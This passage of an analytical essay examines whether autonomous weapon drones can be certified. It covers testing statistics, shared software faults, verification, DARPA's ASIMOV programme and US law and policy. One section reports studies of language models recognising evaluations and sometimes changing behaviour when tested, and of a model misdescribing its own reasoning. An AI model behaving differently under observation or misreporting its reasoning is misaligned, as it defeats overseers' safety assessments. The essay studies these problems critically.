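Small differences between the test and actual use can change the result by more than the margin testers are trying to measure. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the measured safety of language models can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format. A test of 5,900 cases per group can establish that a drone's result is within one percentage point of a pilot's, but not if switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions moves the result by five points.

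The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar gap for general-purpose AI, and concludes that benchmark performance doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. In one medical study it cites, models that had done well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

Written dilemmas don't test perception, which may be where a drone makes most of its mistakes. A drone that gets 3,000 written cases about ambulances right probably misjudges fewer than one such case in 1,000. But if its camera mistakes one ambulance in fifty for a supply truck at dusk, it will still attack about 2% of the ambulances it meets at dusk, and another 3,000 written cases wouldn't reveal this.

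Test cases can also resemble one another too closely. Arkin and colleagues plan to simulate many variants of a single mission, which explores that mission well but provides less evidence than the same number of unrelated trials would. To estimate how many independent trials the tests are equivalent to, testers can roughly divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per mission and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results are within a mission, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 missions, 30 variants of each and a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 trials provide only about as much evidence as 194 independent ones. If the drone never failed, the testers could rule out a failure rate above about 1.5%, rather than the 0.1% they would calculate if they treated all the trials as independent.

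An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the cases the drone faces. Suppose the drone makes a terrible mistake only when low sun shines on a wet tarpaulin, which normally happens in one mission in 1,000. An enemy who discovered this could hang wet tarpaulins wherever a strike on civilians would embarrass the army that sent the drone. An enemy could also exploit the drone's good behaviour, for example by putting stretchers in ammunition trucks. Commanders could learn little about either tactic from the old failure rate.

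Engineers would respond by updating the software, but the test results would apply only to the old version. Waymo decides whether each new release is ready before putting it on the road. Rerunning old simulations is easy, but the engineers have already seen those cases and may have fixed only the mistakes that show up in them, so testers need new ones too. An army that updated its drones every month and required 3,000 new surrender trials each time would need 36,000 a year. If it updated them less often, its enemies would have longer to exploit each fault.

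### A thousand copies of one mistake

Drones that run the same software share its faults. Suppose each of 1,000 pilots independently has a 1% chance of having misunderstood the rules so badly that they would fire on stretcher-bearers. On average there will be ten such pilots, and there will almost never be more than 25. Now suppose the army buys 1,000 drones, and there is a 1% chance that their shared software contains the same mistake. The average is still ten dangerous drones, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

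Testing more copies adds little, because running the same case on 1,000 identical drones is close to running it once. The extra runs might reveal a loose cable in one drone, but they are no more likely than a single run to reveal a fault that all the drones share. A shared fault could also cause every drone to make the same mistake on the same morning, before anyone had investigated the first report.

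One advantage of identical copies is that once engineers find the fault, they can correct every drone at once, whereas an army has to retrain its pilots one by one. Finding the fault early is therefore much more valuable, which is a reason to deploy only a few drones at first, even if the tests went well.

### Models that recognise a test

The results will also mislead if the machine behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen's engineers designed their cars to do this, but language models can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

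*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) collected 746 transcripts, some from tests of AI systems and some from real use, and asked 12 language models which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more testlike 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, so models released since then can probably do better still.

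A model can recognise a test without acting on it, but *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length do sometimes change their behaviour when they detect one. Some of these changes would make a model look safer than it is. Others would make it look less safe, because it may comply more readily with a harmful request if nothing real seems to be at stake.

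Some evidence also suggests that the effect is usually small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who tested whether 25 models complied with requests more or less often depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. Only five showed a gap of more than 1%. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models behave much the same whether or not they mention being in a test.

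This should reassure chatbot users more than weapons certifiers. A gap of one percentage point would use up the whole margin in the test with 5,900 cases per group, and test results alone can't show whether a particular model is one of the five. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment (a judgment of whether a model's aims and behaviour are what its developers intended) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A weapons certifier should also decline to give a judgment if the system appears to recognise the test.

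How far these findings apply to the drone depends on its software. A simple program that classifies vehicles wouldn't detect that it was in a simulator, although it might do better there because the simulated roads had no dust. The findings are more relevant if the drone uses a language model to weigh the hospital against the trucks. Testers could make the simulation harder to distinguish from a mission, or examine the model's internals. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Their method requires access to the model's internals, which an army could insist on when it buys the drone.

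### Simulation, staged fielding and narrow use

Defenders of certification can reply that simulation makes large numbers of trials practical for the drone, which could fly 309,000 missions overnight on enough computers. But if each mission lasted half an hour, 20 pilots working full time would need about four weeks to fly 5,900 missions and nearly four years to fly 309,000.

More runs also don't correct a simulator's errors. If the simulated drivers always surrender with both hands up, a million runs won't show what the drone does when a wounded driver can raise only one. Testers can find errors like this by checking the simulator's predictions against reality. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that developers of language models state, before releasing a model, how often they expect it to misbehave, then compare this with what users encounter.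 Models that use tools were the hardest to simulate, because the simulation may have to recreate whatever the tools act on. This problem is extreme for a drone, since its first missile changes where everyone on the road goes next.

Staged fielding would provide the real cases needed for this check. Kalra and Paddock recommend small pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. They also describe how developers put trained drivers in self-driving cars to take over in an emergency, then worked out what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. An army could similarly test a drone's software without letting it kill anyone, by having it recommend a decision on every real mission while a human pilot decides whether to fire. After 3,000 missions, the army would have a record of the software's recommendations on real roads and in real weather.

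That record would still have gaps. When the software would fire and the pilot doesn't, the trucks drive away and nobody may learn what was in them. Enemies also won't adapt to the software's behavior until it controls the missiles. So at some point the army would have to let a few drones fire by themselves, and some of what it learned would come from wrongful deaths. RAND argues in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* that widespread use would make driverless cars safer sooner because they would learn faster. The argument is weaker for the convoy drone as long as a remote pilot can do the job about as well.

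The most convincing reply is to certify the drone only for narrow conditions. Waymo's record benefits from such limits. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo says the cities in its data get no appreciable snow. A certificate could similarly limit the drone to desert roads in daylight, with no buildings within two kilometres. A few thousand trials might cover those conditions fairly well, provided the drone could detect when it had left them.

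But on an empty desert road, the drone mainly has to tell army trucks from other vehicles and notice when somebody surrenders. Testers can check both without asking anyone to compare the drone's morals with a pilot's. This certificate wouldn't cover the convoy beside the hospital, which is the kind of case that made a moral test seem necessary.

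## What could be tested instead of resemblance to humans?

A drone could do as well as human pilots in every comparison and still have a fault that its engineers would have found by reading its software. The argument for certification rules this out with its sixth premise, that no other method of testing would have found a disqualifying fault that the judges missed. The main rivals to the moral Turing test check the machine against a written standard rather than for its resemblance to humans, so they depend on who writes the standard and how well.

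### Verifying how the drone decides

Arnold and Scheutz want testers to verify how a system reaches its decisions. It passes if people can follow its reasoning, the reasoning uses explicit norms, and the system reliably behaves as required.

The best-known weapon design of this kind is Arkin's ethical governor. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), people generally credit Arkin's group with the first program that reasoned explicitly about ethics. The governor sits between the targeting software and the missile. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes it as suppressing, restricting or changing any attack that the laws of war and the rules of engagement don't permit.

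Suppose the convoy drone's governor reads 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the target is in the kill zone and whether a protected building is within the blast radius. These facts can combine in about a million (2²⁰) ways, so a computer can check them all and establish that the governor never permits a strike when a protected building is within the blast radius. This is a simple case of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. *Mechanical Conscience* credits Dennis and colleagues with techniques for verifying ethical governors. A proof is much stronger evidence than 3,000 trials without a failure, which can't rule out a failure rate just below one in 1,000.

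But the proof assumes that the facts reaching the governor are true. If the drone's camera mistakes an ambulance for a supply truck, the governor will permit the strike while still behaving as its designers proved it would. The specification may also leave something out, such as the school gym full of wounded people. To cover proportionality, someone would have to write down how much risk to patients is acceptable to destroy two supply trucks.

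Learned systems are harder to verify. A neural network that recognises trucks has no readable rule about trucks, only millions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody can check it on every possible image. One solution is to split the system in two. *Mechanical Conscience* describes recent designs, including one called GRACE, in which learned components assess risks and a separate part reasons about obligations in explicit symbols that people can read and dispute. If the drone mistook an ambulance for a supply truck and fired, investigators could use the symbolic part to find out why it fired on a supposed supply truck, but not why it misidentified the ambulance.

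Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, could help with the learned part. Researchers look for internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as a hospital, then change that activity and see whether the output changes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used methods like these to trace how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, as taught in school, which was not the method they had traced.

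The same researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpretability might reveal that a drone was responding to red crosses instead of hospitals, which would be a good reason to reject it. But testers could also look for such a fault and miss it. So for now these methods are better for finding reasons to reject a learned system than for verifying it in the way Arnold and Scheutz want.

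### Writing the tests first

In *Exploratory moral code*, the philosopher Sean Welsh defines a set of moral test cases and develops code that can pass them. He took this method from test-driven development, a software engineering practice in which programmers write a test before the code, then work on the code until it passes. Highstead, West and colleagues use the same approach to design a moral agent based on a model of human thinking.

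Testers examine the machine's answer and its reasoning, and the machine passes if both are what the case requires. For example, the driver of the first truck might raise his hands. To pass, the drone must hold its fire because he has surrendered, not because the truck has left the kill zone.

In an interview with Christoph Bartneck (2020) in *The Good Robot*, Welsh explained how he builds up the reasoning. A program needs little more than the value of a life to decide that it should throw the switch in the trolley problem. In a second case, a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five. A program that only counted lives would throw the switch, as required, but would also kill the patient. Welsh's solution is to have the program also consider whether the people involved had accepted the risk. A drone could use the same distinction to tell the convoy's drivers, who are soldiers,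 from the patients in the hospital.

However, Welsh's method solves a problem only when given a complete description of everything relevant, stated in logic, and a drone on a mission doesn't get one. Welsh told Bartneck that the open world, where brand new things can happen, is different.

Welsh also thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to give a machine the idea of the reasonable person, which lawyers use to fill gaps in written law. He compared the whole project to the eighteenth-century search for a way to find longitude at sea, and expected it to take another 40 or 50 years. That estimate now looks too long for getting sensible answers from a machine, since people already rate language models' moral advice about as highly as a professional ethicist's. But those models lack the readable code that made Welsh's approach attractive.

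His practical advice was to start where people already agree. A robot meant for Christchurch, New Zealand, should do whatever would stand up in a local court, and that would cover a large part of morality. The same approach would suit the gravest wrongs a weapon could commit. Testers could write cases about surrendering soldiers, the wounded and marked ambulances, and reject any drone that failed one. These cases would supply the fixed standard that a veto on grave wrongs needs, but they would not settle what to do about the convoy beside the hospital.

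### Certifying the target and the weapon

Many opponents of autonomous weapons demand "meaningful human control" over each attack. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argues for meaningful human certification instead. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks people in battle are often too rushed and too badly informed for their control to mean much. In April 1994, American pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

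Under Cummings's proposal, commanders would first certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the military would then have to show that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets significantly better than humans would in similar circumstances, responds to unexpected events, and follows the rules of engagement. Cummings thinks that the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for well-mapped buildings and bridges, but that no weapon met it for moving targets in 2019. Vision software that recognised a school bus on the road could fail when the bus was lying on its side, and engineers couldn't predict when it would make such a mistake.

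Computer vision has improved a lot since then, and a drone might now meet the standard for some moving targets. Cummings thinks armies would be obliged to use a drone that did. Cummings would also end American manufacturers' legal protection for accidents their weapons cause on the battlefield. This would be useful because a company that had to pay for its drone's mistakes would have a reason to want a demanding test.

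But a weapon can pass the second kind of certification and still kill the wrong people if the first has gone wrong. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had used faulty maps to locate a warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb was guided by GPS, so a more accurate one would have hit the embassy too.

Cummings's standard also brings back the comparison with humans. Testers still have to decide which pilots a drone must outperform and run enough trials to show that it does, even though it no longer has to resemble a pilot. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) makes certification only one of four requirements for using these weapons, alongside authority, restriction and accountability.

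### DARPA's attempt to measure ethics

In January 2024, DARPA asked for proposals to measure a weapon's ethical performance in numbers. The announcement, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, calls for measuring how ethically difficult a particular use of a weapon is and how ready the weapon is for that use. The approach is based on the technology readiness level, a scale from the 1970s for how close a technology is to practical use. DARPA chose autonomous weapons because it considers them the hardest case.

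That December, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Space Daily reports that CoVar is developing a "mathematics of ethics", which represents scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts and uses these to calculate a difficulty rating. Saab is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Saab and MIT Partner with DARPA on ASIMOV Programme*. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the Australian project, told ASU News that international debate had stayed too general and that his team wants to evaluate particular systems.

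The contractors test weapons in simulated missions. DARPA also wants "test ports", where testers can read information from inside the software, including intermediate steps in its reasoning. This partly provides what Arnold and Scheutz ask for, and it lets testers separate ethical mistakes from technical ones. A drone that correctly identifies an ambulance and fires on it needs a different repair from one that fires after misclassifying it as a truck. A certificate has to count both mistakes, because both kill the people in the ambulance.

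A test could check whether the weapon respects humanitarian law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. Unlike DARPA's triage programme In the Moment, ASIMOV doesn't reward a machine for matching one person's tendencies, although a commander's intent could bring some of them back.

DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks. Coverage, the share of scenarios that a benchmark can score, should be 80% after the first year and 95% after the second. Repeatability should be 68% and then 95%. In DARPA's example, 30 of 50 slightly different scenarios get the same score, so repeatability is 60%. But elsewhere in the same document, DARPA defines repeatability as how often the benchmark gives the correct score. A benchmark that always gave the same wrong score would have perfect repeatability under the definition implied by the example. To apply the other definition, someone must already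 know how ready the weapon is.

T. J. Klausutis, who manages DARPA's programme, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA isn't writing a formal standard, so a good score wouldn't replace the legal review that a new weapon needs.

Critics have attacked both the choice of who does the work and the idea behind it. The New Republic reported a budget of $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025, and quoted a philosopher from a rejected team who mocked the idea of paying Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons it will make. Raytheon does have a conflict of interest, which DARPA's plan reduces by having a government team check the benchmarks independently and an outside group advise on ethics.

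Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for robot arms control, objects that ethics isn't quantitative, because people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. That seems true of character, but testers could still count how often a drone fires on people who have surrendered. His objection is stronger for proportionality, where testers would first have to agree on what to count. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, thinks it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics, which suggests that even a failed programme would be informative.

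### Scoring the drone and the convoy

Arkin and colleagues, two of whom work at Lockheed Martin, propose a score called the Autonomy Readiness Level. DARPA funded their work. They base the score on an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a large claim about a system into smaller ones until there is evidence for each.

Their top claim is that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so they divide it into claims that the weapon is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, which are the US Defense Department's five principles for AI. They keep dividing these until they reach claims that observations can prove. They describe the convoy mission as an example but don't score it. Part of the argument might look like this.

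| Principle | A smaller claim | Evidence from the simulated convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | It takes care near protected buildings | It located the hospital before deciding whether to fire |
| Equitable | It doesn't mistake some civilians for fighters more than others | Its error rate is the same for civilian drivers of different ethnic groups |
| Traceable | Investigators can find out why it fired | The log records what it detected and which rule it applied |
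| Reliable | It recognises its targets | Its labels match what was really on the road |
| Governable | It stops when something goes wrong | It called off the attack when stretchers came into view |

The table oversimplifies the argument, because several of the principles are mainly about people. Under the responsibility principle, users should exercise judgment, and under the equity principle, organisations should take deliberate steps against bias, but a simulated flight can't show whether they did either.

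The score has three inputs. Ethical difficulty depends on the mission and would be higher beside the hospital than on an empty road. Testers judge ethical capability from the weapon's design and testing records, for example whether it can estimate a blast radius or wait for a better moment. They assess both before simulating many variants of the mission. Ethical activity is what the weapon does in those simulations.

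The score should account for the difficulty of the setting, because a clean record in an empty desert is less impressive than one beside a hospital. Including capability is riskier, because a drone that fires on a protected building shouldn't get credit for having an excellent map of such buildings.

For each of the five principles, the weapon gets a number for legality and sometimes a letter for ethics beyond the law. Zero means the proposed use is illegal. One means minimal legal compliance, as defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers mean larger percentage improvements over that minimum.

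Suppose testers run 1,000 variants of the convoy mission, and in 200 of them a strike would be unlawful. The lawyer sets the baseline at four unlawful strikes, and the drone makes three. That is 25% fewer than the baseline. But the drone correctly held its fire in 98.5% of the 200 cases, compared with 98% for the baseline, an improvement of only about half a per cent. The drone's number could depend on which percentage the testers use. A difference of one strike could also easily be luck.

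It is also strange for a lawyer to allow four unlawful strikes, since the law permits none. But if the lawyer sets the baseline at zero, no drone can improve on it, and the higher numbers are meaningless.

The letters raise other problems. An A is for double intention, which means trying to reduce harm to civilians instead of merely not aiming at them. The drone might earn it by waiting for the trucks to pass the hospital, although the law may already require that. A B is for honour. A C is for assurance about whether the war itself is just, which a drone could hardly determine by watching a road. A D is for helping soldiers with difficult choices, such as what to do about a driver who turns out to be a child.

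People still make the moral judgments, but they make most of them before the test. The lawyer decides what counts as compliance, and other people decide which claims go into the argument and what makes a mission difficult. Because the standard is written in advance, outsiders can criticise it and nobody can adjust it to suit a particular drone's results, as they could if a panel compared the drone with a pilot afterwards. However, a panel could respond to something that the people who wrote the standard didn't foresee.

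### A drone that noticed bystanders and ignored them

Kitware and its partners have made more progress on calculating scores. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) divide the same five principles into 43 attributes, then into 121 behaviours and 135 things that a simulator can measure. They tested a simple program that flies a small drone over an area to find and report military targets, such as a mobile radar.

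Diller and colleagues ran the drone in 215 simulated configurations and focused on five attributes. The drone was good at detecting objects and classifying enemies and civilian bystanders, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it shouldn't have, even in scenarios rated as easy. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

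The sixth premise assumes that other methods won't find disqualifying faults of this kind. A test of written dilemmas would have missed this one, because the fault was in how the drone acted on what it saw. Judges in a comparative test might have caught it if they had read accurate accounts of the flights. But the program was simple, so this result doesn't show that the benchmark would catch a subtler fault in a better drone.

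The scoring rule also has a serious flaw. Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and a drone's score for a group of checks is the *lowest* difficulty among those it passed. The share of checks it passed is a separate figure, which Diller and colleagues call confidence. Their example has three checks, with difficulties 30, 50 and 80.

| Run | Checks passed | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
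| First | All three | 30 | 100% |
| Second | All but the easiest | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | 40 | 83% |

The drone would have scored 30 if it had passed every check in both runs, but it scored 40 because it failed the easiest one. If that check was to hold fire when a man raises his hands in broad daylight, a certifier who required a score of at least 40 would approve the drone that shot him and reject one that made no mistakes. The confidence figure falls, so Diller and colleagues haven't hidden the failure, but a certifier must never use the score without that figure. The word "confidence" may also mislead people, because a figure of 95% means that the drone passed 95% of its checks, not that anyone can be 95% sure it is safe.

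A check's difficulty rating is that of its easiest condition, so recognising a vehicle through thick fog at noon is rated easy because of the daylight. This stops drones from getting too much credit for a success, but some of the scenarios rated easy in which they failed may actually have been hard.

Diller and colleagues acknowledge that breaking the principles down takes a lot of work by people who understand both robotics and the mission. They also can't use a simulation to test whether the off switch works or whether the drone can withstand tampering. A longer simulation might reveal other problems. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures the legal and moral risk in language models' choice of targets. It runs several models through many turns because earlier research suggests that single-turn tests miss risks that emerge over time.

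### Weighing soldiers against civilians

Any score that combines several values needs weights, and those weights can decide the result. Researchers at the University of New South Wales, another DARPA contractor, show this with an invented weapon and two scenarios in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025). The first scenario scores 15 for protecting one's own forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. The higher a scenario's total, the more favourable it is to use the weapon there.

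Akay and colleagues want a computer to set the weights, because it may have to compare far more simulated situations than people could review. One of their methods looks at how much each value varies across the simulations, and gives 0.54 to protecting forces and 0.46 to proportionality. The totals are then

Scenario 1: 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94

Scenario 2: 0.54 × 8 + 0.46 × 10 = 8.92

so the first scenario wins. Another method also uses an expert's expectations, which changes the weights to 0.07 and 0.93. The first scenario's total falls to 4.77 and the second's rises to 9.86, so the ranking reverses.

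Akay and colleagues take this to show the importance of human judgment, but the second method gives a value more weight when the simulation's result differs from what the expert expected, not when the expert thinks the value is important. The expert expected 90% of the variation in proportionality to come from the second scenario, and the simulation's figure was 80%. If the expert had guessed exactly 80%, proportionality would have had a weight of zero, and the first scenario would have won again.

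Akay and colleagues state a more disturbing consequence of the first method. If casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little and should get less weight. This makes some sense for choosing between options, since a harm that is the same in all of them gives no reason to prefer one. But if all of an army's plans would kill many civilians, the ranking would largely ignore those deaths, when the right decision might be to reject every plan.

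Akay and colleagues leave the final choice to a commander, who also approves the measures beforehand. This is a real safeguard if the commander can see the civilian deaths behind each total and can reject every option, but a much weaker one if the simulation presents only the highest-ranked plans. Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to decide by itself whether to fire, in which case nobody would review the weights before launch.

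## Would a passed test permit deployment under current law and policy?

An army couldn't deploy the convoy drone just because it had passed a moral Turing test. No treaty or public American policy treats a pass as permission to use a weapon. So the seventh premise in the argument for certification, that law and military policy allow commanders to field a weapon on this evidence, is false if a pass is the only evidence. But the trials behind the pass could still be useful to the officials who review weapons, because they want some of the same information.

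### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires any state that has joined the protocol to determine, when it studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, whether international law would forbid using it in some or all circumstances. The state makes this determination itself, usually through lawyers in its defence ministry or armed forces. No international body checks the result, and the state doesn't have to publish it. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its own policy has required legal reviews of new weapons since the 1970s.

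Lawyers reviewing a weapon normally look at whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target, and whether a treaty bans it. A rifle passes easily even though soldiers can murder prisoners with it, because the review covers the weapon's normal use and the law deals with murder separately.

This works less well for the convoy drone, because its software does part of the rifleman's job and, unlike a rifle, can mistake an ambulance for a supply truck. To decide whether a commander could lawfully send the drone to a hospital road, the lawyers need to know how often it makes that mistake and whether it can call off an attack. A moral Turing test's simulated missions could supply some of this information. The panel's finding that the drone did no worse than a pilot would add much less, since Article 36 has no exception for weapons that break the law only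 as often as people do. The lawyers could approve the drone for empty desert roads and reject it for towns.

An ordinary review doesn't cover whether the drone is a moral agent or spares the hospital for the right reasons. Critics can raise such questions under the Martens clause, which says that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. Some campaigners argue that killing by machine violates this clause, so reviewers must reject autonomous weapons. Others reply that the clause helps to interpret the law but can't make a weapon illegal by itself. Passing the test wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about whether machines should kill people at all, however good their judgments are.

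### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It sets requirements that a weapon has to meet, but an official quoted by Breaking Defense pointed out that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, must approve a weapon like the convoy drone before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as supervised guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need.

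Realistic tests would also have to show that the drone works as expected against an enemy who adapts. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) lists other safeguards in the directive, including geographical limits on a weapon's use, a way to stop its operation and resistance to enemy manipulation. A record of 3,000 surrender trials would be useful evidence for these reviews, but none of the requirements involves a panel's opinion about whether the drone or a pilot acted less morally.

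The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), this phrase has lacked a clear definition. It doesn't require a person to approve every strike. An officer who marked out the kill zone, knew about the hospital and decided the drone was reliable enough for that road has exercised some judgment over the use of force, even if the drone later chooses which trucks to strike.

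Critics can object that "appropriate" lets officials approve almost anything. Defenders of the wording can reply that the right amount of supervision varies, since a gun that shoots down missiles has to react faster than people can, while a drone hunting fighters in a village needs much closer supervision. Both points seem right. The flexibility makes sense, but it makes the protection depend heavily on the reviewing officials.

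Outsiders can't easily check how well the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons. It told DefenseScoop that it couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). So the public doesn't know which weapons have been reviewed, or whether anyone has submitted the results of a moral test.

### An order to rewrite the directive

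Some Pentagon leaders disliked the 2012 version for the opposite reason. Lawfare reports that they saw its extra review, whose scope and purpose were unclear, as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous weapons. On 5 June 2026, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the department must then review the directive every year to keep up with advances in AI.

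The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to its policy.

Gallego worries that a quick rewrite could lead to less testing and more deaths from friendly fire. He also warns that enemies might cause an autonomous weapon to kill civilians in a country that hosts American bases, so that the country would restrict or close the bases. This would give an enemy a strong reason to look for rare situations in which a drone fails, like the wet tarpaulin in low sun.

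A new version may also have to change what counts as a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants the definition to cover the kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to attacking it. This matters for certification because if software at headquarters labels a bus as an enemy truck and sends its location to a drone, a test of the drone alone may miss the fault that kills the passengers.

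### The Senate committee's rules

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would turn the directive's review process into law, while also urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. To make this possible, people must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon must also record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would help investigators find out, for example, why a drone fired on an ambulance. The Pentagon would also have to collect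 reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The testing clauses would make the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies. But the draft bans using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, regardless of test results. The committee evidently thinks that people should make some decisions themselves, but it doesn't include selecting and killing soldiers among them.

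S. 4682, a Senate bill from the same summer (text on GovInfo), has similar clauses on supervision and stopping an attack, but they apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that supervision isn't appropriate for a drone it designed to fly without a radio link.

A U.S. Senate bill (2026) on Senator Chris Coons's website would sort weapons into two levels by risk to life. A weapon belongs in the lower level if it would pose little or no risk to people when it fails to act as designed. This is sensible for accidents, but it leaves out the people a weapon kills when it works as designed. The convoy drone would be in the higher level because it might hit the hospital, not because it is meant to kill the drivers.

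Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would have the test office publish benchmarks for reliability, robustness, security and the performance of human-machine teams. In the House, Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility", which, like the Pentagon's phrase, would need a definition.

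Neither these provisions nor Article 36 nor the 2023 directive mentions moral competence or requires an assessment of whether a machine judges as well as a human. Kelly's benchmark for human-machine teams comes closest to such an assessment, but a team can do well because the pilot catches the software's mistakes. DARPA is trying to measure ethical performance in its work on readiness levels, but this is research and not a condition for fielding a weapon.

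The committee's draft then stalled. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that on 14 July a motion to end debate on whether to take up the bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Senators tried again to take it up on 27 July. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) still addressed both armed services committees, and the bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December. Congress often finishes this bill in December, so the clauses could still pass, perhaps with changes.

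### Who has time to check?

The committee wants to give more work to a test office whose funding would be cut by two thirds under the Pentagon's budget request. Simulated missions cost little to run, but staff still have to compare the simulator with real flights, invent new cases and investigate strange results. With less money, the office would probably have to rely more on the manufacturer's own tests.

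Military AI projects also follow existing guidance unevenly. In October 2026, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment.

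Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which are nonbinding guidance. The staffing is more worrying, because the division that helps teach people about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and clarify who is responsible for oversight, but hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

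Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater danger than imperfect alignment. This could be true of a weapon that protects soldiers from an attack they can't otherwise stop. The argument is much less convincing for the convoy drone, since a remote pilot can already do the job about as well. Monitoring doesn't have to delay fielding, because it happens afterwards, and without it an army may never find out that a certificate was wrong.

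### What states agreed in Geneva

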